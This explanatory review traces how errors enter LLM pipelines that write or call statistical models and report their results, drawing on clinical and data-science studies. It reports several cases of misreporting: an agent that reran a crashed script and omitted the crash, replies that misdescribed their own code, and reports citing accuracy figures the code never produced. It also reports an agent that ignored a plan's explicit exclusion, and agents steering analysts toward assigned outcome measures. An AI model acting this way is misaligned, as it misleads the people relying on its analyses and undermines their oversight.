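# Tracing errors in LLM pipelines that run and report statistical models

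## What does an LLM do when it runs a statistical model and reports the result?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, including computer code. A statistical model is much narrower. A logistic regression, for example, might use a few facts about a patient to estimate the probability of one event, such as death within a year. Doctors and analysts now use the two together. They type a question in ordinary language, and an LLM writes or starts the computation that should answer it, then describes the result in prose.

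A pipeline is the chain of steps from the question to the written report. An LLM is an agent if it chooses its own next steps in the pipeline, by writing code or calling other software. The statistical model in the pipeline is a classical predictive model, meaning any statistical or machine-learning model that is not an LLM. Examples are logistic regression, random forests (which average the answers of many decision trees), and Cox models of survival times. The model returns numbers, and the LLM turns them into the sentences that people read.

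### The stages

Take a hospital that wants to know whether a patient will be back within 30 days of discharge. The work runs through eight stages.

1. The question. "Will this patient be readmitted?" has to become something a computer can estimate: which event, within what time, under what care.
2. The choice of data. Someone, or the LLM, picks the records and the columns.
3. The code. A program loads the records and turns entries such as "diabetes: yes" into numbers.
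4. The model. The program either fits a model, which means finding the coefficients that best match past patients, or passes this patient's numbers to a model that somebody fitted earlier.
5. The diagnostics. These are tests of whether the data and the model meet the conditions that the later steps need.
6. The numerical output: a probability, perhaps with an interval and some warnings.
7. The summary. The LLM puts the output into words.
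8. The human decision. A doctor books a follow-up visit, or doesn't.

An agent may repeat earlier stages, but each stage works only with what an earlier one passed to it. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe how a sign of uncertainty changes form, use or reader as it moves from one part of an LLM-based system to the next. For example, a risk of 0.40 may begin as a number in memory, then trigger an automatic rule, then reach a doctor as a phrase. If the number is lost along the way, later stages can't recover it, however careful they are.

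An LLM that runs a statistical model also seems to influence which question the human asks. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned each LLM agent an outcome measure to favour. Of the expert analysts who worked with these agents, 92% chose the measure their agent favoured.

### Writing the model or calling one

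Pipelines differ most at the model stage. In some, the LLM writes and fits the model itself. Zhang and Coston studied this with 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each request for Python code described a prediction problem, listed the variables and included ten example rows. The LLM replied with a program and an explanation of it. The LLM chose whatever the request didn't specify, such as which rows to train on.

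In other pipelines, the statistical model already exists, and the LLM prepares its input and reports its output. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes one such pipeline for children with suspected appendicitis. An LLM reads a clinical note and fills in a fixed form. Simple rules then check each entry against limits, such as 35 to 42°C for body temperature, and mark impossible values as missing. An XGBoost model (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) computes the risk, and the LLM writes the report. When asked to diagnose 202 children directly, the small model Llama 3.1 missed 21 of 86 cases of appendicitis. When the same LLM only filled in the form and XGBoost did the predicting, the system missed 2. However, the researchers generated the notes from tables, and real notes are messier.

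In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell and colleagues compared agents that looked up documents, ran code, or called ready-made calculators. The calculators helped most. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, they cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents that used GPT models and from 88% to 16% for agents that used LLaMA. Newer models would presumably make far fewer errors without the calculators, and so gain less from them.

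An LLM that uses a fixed calculator still has to choose one that suits the patient and collect its inputs from scattered records, as *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) points out. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting LLMs to tools, makes it easier to call a calculator but not to choose one. The distinction between fixed tools and LLM-written ones is also not always sharp. In *AgentMD*, an LLM agent first wrote 2,164 risk calculators from published papers, with an accuracy of over 85% on quality checks, and then selected among them for each patient. These calculators are fixed by the time the agent calls them, but a few hundred could be faulty.

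A fixed model applies the same arithmetic to every patient, so someone tracing an error can limit the search to the inputs, the choice of tool, the report and whether the model suits the patient. An LLM that writes fresh code can change any part of that arithmetic from one run to the next, which widens the search. Either approach can produce silent errors, where the program finishes normally but returns a wrong number that looks plausible.

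### What the numbers mean

An invented readmission model will make the arithmetic concrete:

log-odds = −4.0 + 0.04 × age + 0.8 × diabetes

Diabetes is 1 for a patient who has it and 0 for one who does not. The model's score s is the natural logarithm of the odds of readmission, which are the probability of readmission divided by the probability of no readmission. The score converts to a probability p with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A 70-year-old with diabetes scores −4.0 + 2.8 + 0.8 = −0.4, which gives a predicted probability of readmission of 0.40, or about 40 in 100 patients with the same inputs.

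An interval puts a range around such an estimate, showing differences in uncertainty that the single figure hides. Two patients might both have an estimated risk of 0.40, one with an interval from 0.37 to 0.43 and the other with an interval from 0.15 to 0.70, perhaps because the training data held few people like the second patient.

Predictions can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 0.40 have the event.

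A model can rank patients very well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Bateni and Abdolali's appendicitis model had an AUROC of 0.982 on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, which is close to a perfect ranking. Its calibration error was 0.167. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten bins by size, compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of children who had appendicitis, and averaged the gaps. The scores were too high. Under the researchers' estimated correction, a raw score of 0.50 corresponds to a risk of only about 0.05, so an LLM that reported it as "an even chance" would badly mislead the doctor even though it described the output accurately. Rescaling the scores reduced the calibration error to 0.039 and left the AUROC at 0.982, since rescaling keeps the patients in the same order. The researchers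 fitted and tested the rescaling on the same children, so the improvement may be smaller on new patients.

### A real case: heart failure

*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed predictive model with LLM explanations. The data cover 30,021 people in western Sweden after a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure, 22% of whom died within a year. An XGBoost model predicts each patient's risk of dying within a year, and patients above a threshold become candidates for home care. The model's AUROC is 0.804, with a 95% interval from 0.792 to 0.816 (a range for its performance across patients, not for any one patient's risk). Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.135, which is somewhat better than the score of about 0.17 from predicting 22% for every patient.

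Four LLM "agents" then explain each prediction, though each one only answers a set prompt and runs no code. All four use GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They cover how certain the prediction is, what costs and benefits follow, how to reduce the uncertainty, and how to manage later risks.

The worked example in the paper is an invented 86-year-old man with a score of 0.1 against a threshold of 0.24. The system labels him low risk and recommends that he stay in ordinary hospital care, as the threshold rule implies. But the LLM's explanation gives a total cost of −0.6, where a negative cost is a benefit, while the four parts it lists (−0.294, −0.144, 0.108 and 0.054) add up to −0.276.

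The total is right, but all four parts are wrong. The prompts list how many patients the model classifies correctly and wrongly at each threshold, and Yu and colleagues give the cost of each outcome. At a threshold of 0.1, the correct parts calculated from these figures are −0.640, −0.320, 0.234 and 0.125, which add up to −0.601. The LLM appears to have multiplied the percentage shares of the costs (49, 24, 18 and 9) by 0.6, which doesn't work when some parts are negative and others positive.

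The clinician's screen shows the total, the shares and an accompanying explanation, but not the four wrong parts. The explanation attributes the benefit to avoiding unnecessary home care, but in the cost table, patients who receive home care get the benefit and patients who stay in standard care get zero. The −0.6 is correct as an average over all the test patients at a threshold of 0.1, but the summary presents it as a finding about this man at "the current threshold".

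A clinician from the project rated the explanations for ten invented patients on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.20 for the account of certainty, 2.10 for the account of costs and 1.70 for the advice on future risks. With only one rater and an old LLM, the exact scores matter little, but their order is plausible, since the LLM did best where it stayed closest to the statistical model's output.

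### Faithful and valid

An error can be in the summary or in the analysis. A summary is faithful if it states what the computation returned, even if the computation was wrong. An analysis is valid if its data, method and assumptions suit the question. The heart-failure explanation was unfaithful about costs, regardless of how good the mortality model was.

Zhang and Coston's study has many examples of the opposite fault. In one task, staff at a child-welfare hotline need to know how much danger a child faces if nobody intervenes. The historical records include children whom the agency investigated and helped, and that help may have lowered their later risk. A model trained on all the records therefore estimates risk under the agency's past decisions rather than risk without intervention. Under certain assumptions, training only on the cases where nobody intervened fixes this.

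When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the five newest models wrote suitable code in 34 of 150 replies. In another 86, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not fix it. Of those 86 replies, 63 openly warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. In a parallel task on job training, one reply accurately said of its own model, "It does not estimate earnings without training", but the analysis was still invalid for its purpose.

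Some replies made misleading claims about their own code. In one, the code trained a model on all the children, but the accompanying text described a ranking by risk "if a case were not screened in". When the prompt explained the setting, such claims appeared in 131 of 1,619 replies from the older models and 2 of 1,350 from the newer ones. The newer models seem to describe their code much more honestly, and when given that explanation, they nearly always wrote suitable code too. Without it, they often wrote an unsuitable model but described it honestly.

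### One sentence, two errors

The 70-year-old with diabetes in the earlier example has a risk of 0.40. If the code reads the diabetes entry as 0, perhaps because the file contains "Y" where the code checks for "yes", the score falls to −4.0 + 2.8 = −1.2 and the risk to 0.23. The LLM then writes "readmission is unlikely", which fairly describes the incorrect risk of 0.23.

Now suppose the code reads the entry correctly and the model returns 0.40, but the LLM again writes "readmission is unlikely". This time the number is right and the summary is unfaithful, because two patients in five is a lot to call "unlikely". Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found nine LLMs unreliable at choosing such words.

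| | Code misreads the entry | LLM misdescribes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | diabetes: yes | diabetes: yes |
| Value that reaches the model | 0 | 1 |
| Log-odds | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Predicted risk | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Summary | "readmission is unlikely" | "readmission is unlikely" |

The top and bottom rows are the same for both errors, so a doctor who has the record and the summary cannot tell which error occurred. The two errors need different fixes. Fixing the misread entry requires changing the code, and the error probably affects every patient with diabetes whose file has the same format. Fixing the misdescription requires changing how the LLM words its results. If the hospital automatically phones everyone with a risk above 0.30, the patient with the misread entry also misses a call, while the patient with the misleading summary still gets one.

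Errors like the misread entry do happen. Bateni and Abdolali compared 31 of their generated notes with the original tables and found 21 mistakes in about 620 checks, including a missing value that had become a zero. Their range checks would not catch a false 0 for diabetes, because 0 is a valid value. The error would show up if someone compared the second row of the table, the value that reached the model, with the patient's record. Software tools can save such evidence as they run, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists call logs, provenance tags (labels that record where a value came from) and intermediate results among the benefits of using them. A log of only the final risk, 0.23, would not reveal the error.

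## Which errors enter when the LLM writes the code or calls the model?

The mistake in the readmission example is easy to find because the correct risk is available for comparison. In a real analysis, nobody knows the correct answer yet, so researchers count an agent's errors by giving it a problem that people have already solved and comparing the two analyses step by step.

Wu, Fu and colleagues did this in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), using records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The data cover 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina, and 118,255 clinic visits between 2008 and 2020. Doctors had already published a survival analysis of these eyes, along with the data and the script that produced the results. One of those doctors helped check the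 agent's work.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as the agent. They tested it in three forms: Chat, an ordinary conversation; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom and may pick its own programming language. They also gave it three levels of help. At the first level, it received only the data and had to propose research questions. At the second, it received three outcomes to study, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. At the third, it received a finished plan and only had to carry it out. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Of these, 18 included an analysis, and one of those 18 failed completely.

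Most of the agent's problems arose when it turned a plan into code. The earlier stages went well. Two graders gave its 18 research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, although three of them needed information that the file didn't contain. The agent chose suitable methods, including Cox models, in all nine of its own plans.

A Cox model gives a hazard ratio for each input, which is the factor by which the rate of an event is multiplied when that input rises by one unit. The model's concordance, which uses the same scale as the AUROC, is how often the eye with the higher predicted rate in a pair has the event first.

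### The 184 missing eyes

The published analysis of the first outcome, the time an eye took to reach 70 letters on a standard reading chart, used 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs used 5,794. Wu and colleagues traced the error to the code's use of ">", which drops cases exactly on the boundary, instead of "≥", which keeps them. Nobody had told the agent how to treat the boundary, and the program ran without a warning.

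The loss was not apparent from the results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whether or not it included the 184 eyes, and in five of the affected runs the concordance matched the published 0.749. The error therefore did little harm in this dataset. It could do more harm in a dataset where the cases on the boundary differ from the rest, for example if they are patients who had the event on the first day.

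Running the agent again wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since all six Chat and Code runs made it. The LLM also didn't use its background knowledge to correct the mistake. When Wu and colleagues asked it about the published study without giving it any files, it could supply the figure of 5,978, but during the analysis it reported the 5,794 from its own code.

A finished plan with explicit criteria mostly solved this problem. According to the article's text, all eight completed runs given such a plan matched the published cohort, though its table lists 5,809 eyes for one Cowork run.

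### A variable that the plan excluded

The finished plan also contained an instruction, with an explanation, to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model, but the agent included the count in all eight completed runs. One likely reason for leaving it out is that eyes that take longer to improve receive more injections, so the count partly reflects the outcome the model is supposed to explain.

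The published hazard ratio was 1.434 for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start, which means the rate of reaching 70 letters was about 43% higher. The agent's ratio was between 1.430 and 1.436 in four of the eight runs, and between 1.219 and 1.264 in the other four. The lowest ratio is only 15% below the published one, but because a ratio of 1 means no effect, the estimated effect is about half as large (22% instead of 43%).

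A detailed plan did not guarantee correct code. In one Cowork run, the agent wrote the most detailed of its nine plans, which excluded the injection count, but then wrote code that included it and got a hazard ratio of 1.329. In another, it wrote the vaguest plan of the nine but used the right cohort and got a ratio of 1.427. These runs are too few to show that vague plans do no harm, but a reviewer who has approved only the plan has not checked the analysis. Wu and colleagues suggest that LLMs are better at copying a structure they can see than at obeying an instruction to leave something out, and they recommend comparing the formula in the code with the plan line by line.

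### One effect in two units

In five runs, the agent measured starting vision in single letters and got a hazard ratio of 1.075. Eye doctors usually give this ratio per five letters. Hazard ratios multiply, so the equivalent figure is

1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44

which agrees with the published 1.434. The agent's number was right, and its summary copied the number accurately. But a doctor who assumes the usual unit would think that five extra letters raise the rate by 7.5%, when the true figure is about 44%. Multiplying 7.5% by five doesn't give the right answer either, because it comes to only 37.5%.

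### How a coding error became a clinical claim

The worst results came from a Cowork run in which the agent had a finished plan but wrote the analysis in Python instead of R. The plan called for splitting each eye's follow-up into intervals so that values could change over time. The agent's code split the data too finely, into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and the concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Software that compares rows rather than whole eyes counts pairs that the original analysis never compared, which may explain the rise. Someone who saw only the 0.867 would think the agent had found a better model, but the row count in the log pointed to the splitting error.

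In the same run, the second outcome was how long an eye kept a score of at least 70 letters. Eyes that see better at the start should keep good vision for longer, but the agent reported the opposite. It called the result paradoxical and confidently explained it. The error was in the computation, which the agent summarized accurately.

The table compares some of the runs on the first outcome.

| Run | Eyes | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance | Fault |
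|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 | |
| Code, own plan (all three runs) | 5,794 | 1.44, given as 1.075 per letter | 0.749 | Strict inequality; unusual unit |
| Cowork, own plan (second run) | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 | Injection count included |
| Code, finished plan (second run) | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 | Injection count included, with little effect |
| Cowork, finished plan (second run) | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 | Injection count included; too many rows |

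A clinician compared the 17 narrative summaries with the published paper and found 8 fully satisfactory, 7 with one minor issue, and 2 with serious errors. One of those 2 was the summary with the reversed effect. In the other, the agent claimed that the drug aflibercept was better at bringing eyes to 70 letters, although the published analysis found no such difference. Wu and colleagues attribute that claim to the step that turns results into prose.

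They also checked the agent's plainer lists of results against the execution logs, line by line, and the numbers nearly always matched. In one run, the agent's script crashed, and the agent fixed it, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. Most of the serious errors, though, were already in the code before the agent wrote about the results. A well-written summary is also poor evidence that the code was correct. One summary that Wu and colleagues praised for its careful wording about cause and effect came from a run with the 184 missing eyes.

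The study tested one LLM on one dataset, which people had already cleaned, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The published analysis is also an imperfect standard. Later tests showed that it violated an assumption of the Cox model, and it ignored that two eyes can belong to the same patient, and the agent copied both faults.

### Silent errors on a larger scale

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for silent errors across 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks covering scientific, legal, financial and general data analysis. They began with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly checks its plan against the results of its code. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those runs (70%) it gave a normal-looking but wrong answer and reported no failure.

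The researchers sorted the silent errors into five categories:

- the wrong scope or selection of data
- a wrong transformation, such as a faulty merge
- a wrong calculation
- wrong output
- invented or unsupported data

One task required two top-five rankings side by side. An agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other. The result was a tidy table with 25 rows instead of 5. In another task, an agent joined two tables by year and did not detect that the join had dropped a year.

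Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such mistakes while the agent works. The agent must express each step as one of eight "typed operators", such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query, running Python code or submitting an answer. Each operator has fixed fields; a query, for example, must name the tables it uses and the table it creates. RADAR records what each operation returns, such as column names and row counts, and compares later operations with that record. In the ranking task, it blocked a merge of two five-row tables that had no pairing rule, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

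RADAR could do harm by rejecting correct steps, so each of its rules applies only when there is enough evidence. Suppose an agent wants to keep the rows where the country is "United States". If that value is missing from the first few rows, that isn't enough to reject the filter, because the value may appear further down. RADAR rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the column's values. To confirm this, it counts the column's distinct values and checks that the list has exactly that many entries, with no repeats. The count must also be below a set limit. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects "United States" and shows the agent the two real values.

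This rule would catch one version of the misread diabetes entry. If a query selected patients marked "yes" and the complete list of values contained only "Y" and "N", RADAR would reject the query. If the column contained both "yes" and "Y", RADAR would accept the query because "yes" is a real value, and the query would silently omit the patients marked "Y". The rule also applies only to database queries, so an agent that converted the entries in Python could still make the mistake.

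Some results are suspicious without being clearly wrong. A query that returns no rows may contain an error, or there may be no matching cases. RADAR lets such a query run, inspects the values involved and sends its findings to the agent, which decides whether to change anything.

On the same 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, 29% fewer than DS-STAR. Tasks with no answer also fell, from 84 to 24. The improvement varied greatly by category. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but wrong scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Wrong scope was still the most common category, making up more than half of RADAR's silent errors.

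Wrong-scope errors probably persist because RADAR checks whether an operation fits the data but relies on the LLM to interpret the question. If a user asks about customers in 2025 and the agent selects 2024, the query still runs and passes every check because both years are in the column. The missing eyes at Moorfields are similar. Both ">" and "≥" are valid code, and which is right depends on the study's definition of an eligible eye.

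The checks also account for only part of the improvement. When Yan and colleagues turned off the checks and repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead removed RADAR's first stage, which reads the relevant files and records how much of each it has seen, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. A careful first look at the data therefore seems to matter at least as much as checking each operation.

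Most of these tests used the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On one of the benchmarks, switching to GPT-5.6 Luna raised DS-STAR's score from 0.484 to 0.530 and RADAR's from 0.723 to 0.738. So the choice between these two LLMs mattered much less than the software around them. But RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on 72 easy questions about financial data, getting 80.6% right compared with 86.1%.

*DSAEval* (2026) gives a rougher picture of why agents lose marks. The researchers gave 641 data-science problems to agents built on 13 LLMs, and two other LLMs judged the work. Among the 8,308 runs that fell short of full marks, the judges cited incomplete answers in 52.1%, poor understanding of the data in 39.2% and weak statistical reasoning in 35.3%. One run could have several faults. These percentages are a poor measure of how often agents fail, since almost every run lost some marks. The researchers also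 found reports with accuracy figures that the agent's code had never produced. These errors enter when the agent writes its summary, even if it presents the figures as results.

### The wrong statistical test

An agent can understand the data and write working code but still choose a statistical test that doesn't suit the problem. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called P-Bench, with 425 tasks taken from published studies in economics and biology and from teaching material in medical statistics. Each task gives the agent a hypothesis and a dataset. The agent has to choose a test, run it, report a p-value (the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there were no real effect) and decide whether the result is significant (p < 0.05).

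In one example, the task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity, the share of the sample that consists of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in the dataset but still fitted a straight line, and those points produced a highly significant association. A Spearman test, which uses only the rank order of the values, found no significant association.

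The wrong test can also hide a difference. One simulated example compares response times for two groups of web servers, and a few very slow responses distort the averages. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives a p-value of 0.071, so an agent that used it would report no significant difference. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, gives 0.018.

GPT-5.4 made the right decision in 92.9% of the easier tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones. The harder tasks need a more carefully specified model or contain flawed data. With only two possible decisions, an agent will often be right by luck, so Miao and colleagues also compared its p-value with the one from the expert analysis. They converted each p-value to a z-score,

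z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The two z-scores had to be within 0.5 of each other. If the expert p-value is 0.01, for instance, anything from about 0.002 to 0.038 is close enough.

GPT-5.4 met this stricter standard in 64.7% of the easier tasks and 30.5% of the harder ones. In the harder tasks, nearly half of its correct decisions about significance came with a p-value far from the expert's. Some of these may be reasonable disagreements, since more than one test can suit the same question. But an agent that is right about significance for the wrong reasons can't be relied on for a new dataset.

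The researchers then trained two small LLMs, both called Fisher-R1, on simulated problems with known answers, rewarding them mainly for accurate p-values. The larger model performed about as well as GPT-5.4, meeting the stricter standard on 64.2% of the easier tasks and 33.0% of the harder ones.

Miao and colleagues examined one attempt by the smaller Fisher-R1 at each of 425 tasks. It failed 213. In 78 of these failures, it specified the statistical model or the study design incorrectly, and 29 of those 78 involved an unsuitable method. In another 65, it mishandled flawed data. They found no case in which it had the right data and the right statistical model but miscalculated the p-value.

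The smaller Fisher-R1 met the stricter standard in 57.2% of the tasks with clean data, but only 23.1% of those where the researchers had planted problems such as missing or extreme values. An agent that does well on a cleaned dataset, like the one from Moorfields, may do much worse on a hospital's raw records.

### New errors and inherited ones

One mistake can cause many wrong answers in a long analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 68 analyses of about 33 consecutive requests each. The agent's data and variables stay in memory throughout, and many requests depend on earlier ones. A user might define active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, later raise the minimum to 20, and then ask for a result under the original definition.

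The researchers distinguish three kinds of error specific to long analyses. In a context memory error, the agent fails to recall or use earlier information. In a state management error, it uses the wrong version of a definition or result, such as 20 sessions when the user wanted the original 10. Both are new mistakes. In a cascade error, the agent carries out a step correctly but inherits an error from an earlier result.

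Together, these three kinds made up from 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of the wrong answers. Cascade errors were the largest of the three groups. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labelled 3,207 wrong answers. People who labelled 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time, so the broad pattern is probably right even if some labels are wrong.

The best of the five LLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of the requests correctly. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of the analyses. Earlier errors that carried forward could have caused this drop even if the agents weren't making far more new mistakes by the end. For example, if an agent sets a wrong filter at request 3 and does everything else correctly, every later answer that depends on the filter may be wrong, but correcting one line of code would fix them all.

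Inherited errors are only part of the explanation, because some requests were harder than others. Averaged over the five LLMs, accuracy was 44.4% on requests to set up something new and 22.2% on requests to return to an earlier version. An agent that has changed a definition several times can easily return to the wrong version, even if it made each change correctly.

Deleting an agent's stored data and variables during an analysis can remove an inherited error, but it also discards correct work, and the agent can make new mistakes when it rebuilds what it needs. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, deleting its data and variables once during each analysis but leaving the conversation intact. Accuracy improved slightly in analyses that had been going badly and fell substantially in those that had been going well.

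### Wrong calculators, inputs and patients

An agent that calls fixed medical calculators can still choose the wrong one, enter the wrong values, or use a calculator for a patient it doesn't suit.

*RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the first two problems. It connected a small LLM, LLaMA-3-8B, to 387 risk calculators from the medical website MDCalc. The LLM plays three roles in turn: it chooses a calculator, extracts the inputs and runs the calculator, and reviews the work, sending it back if something looks wrong.

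On questions with numerical answers, the review step reduced how often the system chose the wrong calculator from 11.9% to 2.1%. It helped much less with wrong inputs, which fell from 37.1% to 28.8%. A calculator for the wrong disease is probably easy to recognise by its name, but a wrong blood pressure looks much like a right one.

The final answers were correct 76.3% of the time, more often than the inputs were, so the system reached the right answer from wrong inputs in at least 5% of the questions. The questions were multiple choice, so a small mistake in one input may not change the selected option. A test that scores only final answers will therefore miss some of these mistakes, though in practice the same mistake could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

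LLaMA-3-8B dates from 2024, and current LLMs would presumably extract the inputs much more accurately. But the test was easier than clinical work. GPT-4o wrote the questions by choosing values for each calculator's inputs, so the questions always contained the necessary information. In a hospital, the agent would have to search the records for it.

Each question started from a calculator, so a suitable calculator always existed. The test therefore can't measure how often an agent uses a calculator on a patient it doesn't suit. An agent can make this mistake even when its inputs and arithmetic are correct. Suppose the hospital built the earlier readmission model from adult records, and an agent uses it for a nine-year-old without diabetes. The log-odds are −4.0 + 0.36 = −3.64, and the model returns a risk of about 0.03. The LLM might accurately report this as a 3% risk, but the model has no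 data on children to support that figure.

A minimum age stored with the calculator would prevent this error. Other mismatches are harder to detect. Yu and colleagues built their heart-failure model from people in western Sweden after a first hospital diagnosis. If an agent used it for someone on a fourth admission, every input might still be accurate and within its normal range. To notice the mismatch, the agent would need to compare the patient's history with a description of the patients used to build the model before running the calculation.

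## How does uncertainty build up between the data and the conclusion?

An agent can make a mistake in one run and avoid it in the next. It can also make different but equally defensible choices in each run, such as which patients to include. A report usually gives one number from one run, with an interval calculated as if that run's data, code and model were correct. The uncertainty in the number comes from four sources, but the interval usually covers only sampling error.

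- **Sampling error.** The hospital's records cover one set of past patients, and another set would have given slightly different coefficients. The standard error measures this.
- **Model error.** The statistical model may have the wrong form. For example, the risk might jump after age 80 while the model raises the log-odds in a straight line.
- **Choice of analysis.** The LLM decides which rows to keep, what to do about missing values and which model to fit. Another run may decide differently.
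- **The LLM's uncertainty about its own steps.** An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, and therefore to each possible next action. If several actions have similar probabilities, the LLM could easily have done something else.

An LLM's uncertainty about a step doesn't always show how much that step affects the result. The LLM may give equal probability to two names for a variable when the estimate is the same with either. It may also write ">" with near certainty when that choice wrongly drops 184 eyes from the data.

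### Adding up the variance

The law of total variance combines sampling error with the choice of analysis:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | A)] + Var(E[R | A])

R is the estimate, A is the analysis the LLM happens to choose, and E means an average. Ordinary standard errors measure the within-analysis variance, E[Var(R | A)]. The between-analysis variance, Var(E[R | A]), measures how much the average result changes from one analysis to another.

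Suppose five runs on the same hospital records estimate the 70-year-old's readmission risk as 0.40, 0.23, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.03. The within-analysis variance is 0.03² = 0.0009. The mean of the five estimates is 0.34, and their average squared distance from it is 0.00516. The total is

0.0009 + 0.00516 = 0.00606

which is a standard deviation of about 0.08, more than two and a half times the standard error that each run reports. (Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians often do with a small sample of runs, gives 0.09.) A doctor who saw only the first run would get a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.46. A doctor who saw only the second would get 0.17 to 0.29. These intervals don't even overlap, although both runs used the same records to answer the same question.

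Adding more patients would reduce the total uncertainty only slightly if the runs kept disagreeing this much. Four times as many patients would halve the standard error to 0.015, but the total standard deviation would only fall from 0.078 to 0.073. Finding out why the runs disagree would help more. If the 0.23 comes from the misread diabetes entry, correcting it to 0.40 lowers the total standard deviation to about 0.06. Someone has to read the code to find such errors, because the formula doesn't show that 0.23 is a mistake and 0.28 is perhaps a reasonable alternative.

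The mean of 0.34 is also a poor summary because no run produced it, and it falls between a group of estimates near 0.40 and another near 0.25. The doctor would learn more from the five separate results.

### What happens when an LLM repeats an analysis

Real reruns also produce clusters. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six LLMs records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The LLMs had to write code that combined 12 yearly files, identified people reappointed to the same position, and calculated a reappointment rate for each organisation and year. The code also had to fit a linear regression of that rate on the number of appointments and plot the result. Cui and Alexander tested two ways of prompting and four temperature settings, which control how often an LLM picks less likely words. They ran each combination of LLM, prompting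 method and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

The same LLM with the same prompt and settings could produce different regression slopes, and across the study some slopes were positive and others negative. Even a temperature of zero, at which an LLM nearly always picks the most likely word, did not guarantee identical results. The regression step caused few problems. Most departures from a human analyst's results arose while identifying and counting reappointments, because the instructions didn't specify how to order tied records or how to handle missing organisation names.

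The changes of sign are less alarming than they sound, because when the true slope is near zero, a small change in the data can easily reverse the sign of the estimate. Most runs, like the human analyst, found no significant relationship, and only a few gave a result strong enough to suggest a real one. The LLMs also could not inspect their results and revise the code, as an agent could. Still, Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis several times, with LLMs from at least two companies, and reporting the distribution of results.

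Disagreement can be much greater if the agents start with different beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers at Stanford gave agents different personas, which was enough to produce opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Earlier, 42 human research teams had analyzed one of the datasets, on immigration, and their estimates differed with their ideology. The agents reproduced 72% of that ideological gap. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise found that agents with different personas or underlying LLMs reached different but defensible conclusions.

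The Stanford researchers propose reporting an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. In the invented example, only one of the five runs gave a risk as high as 0.41, so a report of 0.41 would have an m-value of roughly 0.2. Five runs are far too few for a good estimate, however. A p-value doesn't measure this probability because it is calculated for one fixed choice of analysis.

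The largest of these rerun studies, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one main claim from each of 180 published studies. Claude analysed each study five times, and the researchers averaged the effect sizes and took a majority vote on the conclusion. They expressed effects as Cohen's d, which is typically the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size.

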